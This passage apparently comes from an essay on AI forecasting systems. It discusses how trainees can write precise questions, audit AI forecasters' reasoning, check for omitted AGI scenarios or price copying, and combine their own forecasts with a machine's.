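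But people also learn from the past, and three countries' nuclear tests give little reason to trust anyone about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was little guide to whose long-run views to believe, and that applies to machines too. Metaculus now offers Autocast, a tool that will forecast almost anything. In Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Metaculus's director of product asks it whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool can produce a number, but neither it nor any person has a track record on questions like that.

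Neither people's nor AI systems' judgement about unprecedented effects has been tested, so it would be wrong to present human judgement about them as a proven skill. AI systems might establish a track record first, because a developer could train one without any knowledge of modern events and ask it to forecast what came next, although it would be difficult to keep all later information out of the training data.

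AI may also take over the work of choosing questions. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells such a system, and writing a question is much easier than finding one that matters. But nobody has a validated test of the ability to find questions that matter, for either people or AI.

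Deciding what matters is a value judgment, so an AI's good record at forecasting oil prices is no reason to leave it to the AI. A forecaster can estimate how many jobs a policy would eliminate and how many lives better medicine would save, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them and defend the choice to the people affected.

### What trainees should practise now

Paying people to answer hundreds of short questions by themselves is hard to justify at these prices. But an employer still needs people who can ask an AI forecaster the right question and tell when its answer is bad, which takes some forecasting skill.

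Trainees can begin by writing questions. Open Philanthropy warns that turning a vague expectation into a precise long-range forecast often takes a lot of skill and effort. AI forecasters make this easier to practise, because a trainee can try several wordings for a few dollars each. Suppose an AI forecaster gives "mass unemployment by 2035" a 12% chance if it means an official unemployment rate above 10%, and a 4% chance if it means that a quarter of people aged 25 to 54 have no job. The trainee must find out which of these the employer is worried about before either forecast is useful.

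Trainees can practise auditing a system's reasoning with Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which prints the explanations of three AI forecasters beside the forecasts of experts and the Metaculus community. A trainer hides the outcomes, and the trainee marks the step in each explanation that seems most likely to be wrong, then gives their own probability. Trainees need a few dozen questions to learn much from this, because a surprising result can follow a sound explanation. Telling the Future lists faults to look for: systems sometimes misapply probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning, miss connections or fail to read a web page.

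The consistency check that employers can use on candidates also shows whether an AI forecaster has left AGI out of a forecast. Suppose it gives a 5% chance that the number of accountants will halve by 2040. In answer to separate questions, it gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035, a 40% chance of the halving if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Together, those answers imply a 15.5% chance of the halving, so the original 5% seems to leave out the possibility of AGI.

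Forecasts copied from a market price are hard to spot, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where an independent forecaster will often land very near the price too. A better test is to tell the system different prices and see how far its forecast moves. If it forecasts 32% when told that the market is at 30%, and 48% when told that it is at 50%, it has moved 16 points for a 20-point change and is giving the price a weight of about 0.8. The system must not be able to look up the real price during the test. On questions about AGI, a system is more likely to copy a survey median or a famous person's prediction, and trainees can test for that in the same way.

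Trainees should also write down their own forecast before they see the machine's. If *h* is the person's forecast, *m* the machine's and *o* the outcome, then

$$\left(\frac{h+m}{2}-o\right)^2=\frac{(h-o)^2+(m-o)^2}{2}-\frac{(h-m)^2}{4}$$

Averaging the machine's and the trainee's forecasts helps more when they differ more. Suppose the machine's Brier score is 0.15, the trainee's is 0.17, and their forecasts typically differ by 25 percentage points. The average scores about 0.144, better than the machine alone, even though the trainee is the worse forecaster. If the trainee sees the machine's forecast first and ends up within 5 points of it, their own score may improve to 0.151, but the average then scores 0.150, almost no better than the machine alone.

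Experiments on forecasting with AI help haven't settled how much people add. In a study of 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave some participants an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, and those participants' accuracy improved by 24 to 28%. In ForecastBench's first round, forecasts from models of that generation were about as accurate as the public's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical person's. The participants may therefore have improved just by moving towards the assistant's answers. We can't tell from this study whether a trained person can improve on a system that forecasts as well as a superforecaster.

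An employer can find out whether a trainee improves on the machine's forecasts by scoring three forecasts on each question: the trainee's first, the machine's, and the trainee's final one after seeing the machine's. If, after a few hundred questions, the trainee's final forecasts on some subject are no better than the machine's, the trainee should stop adjusting the machine's numbers on that subject and use the time to write better questions.
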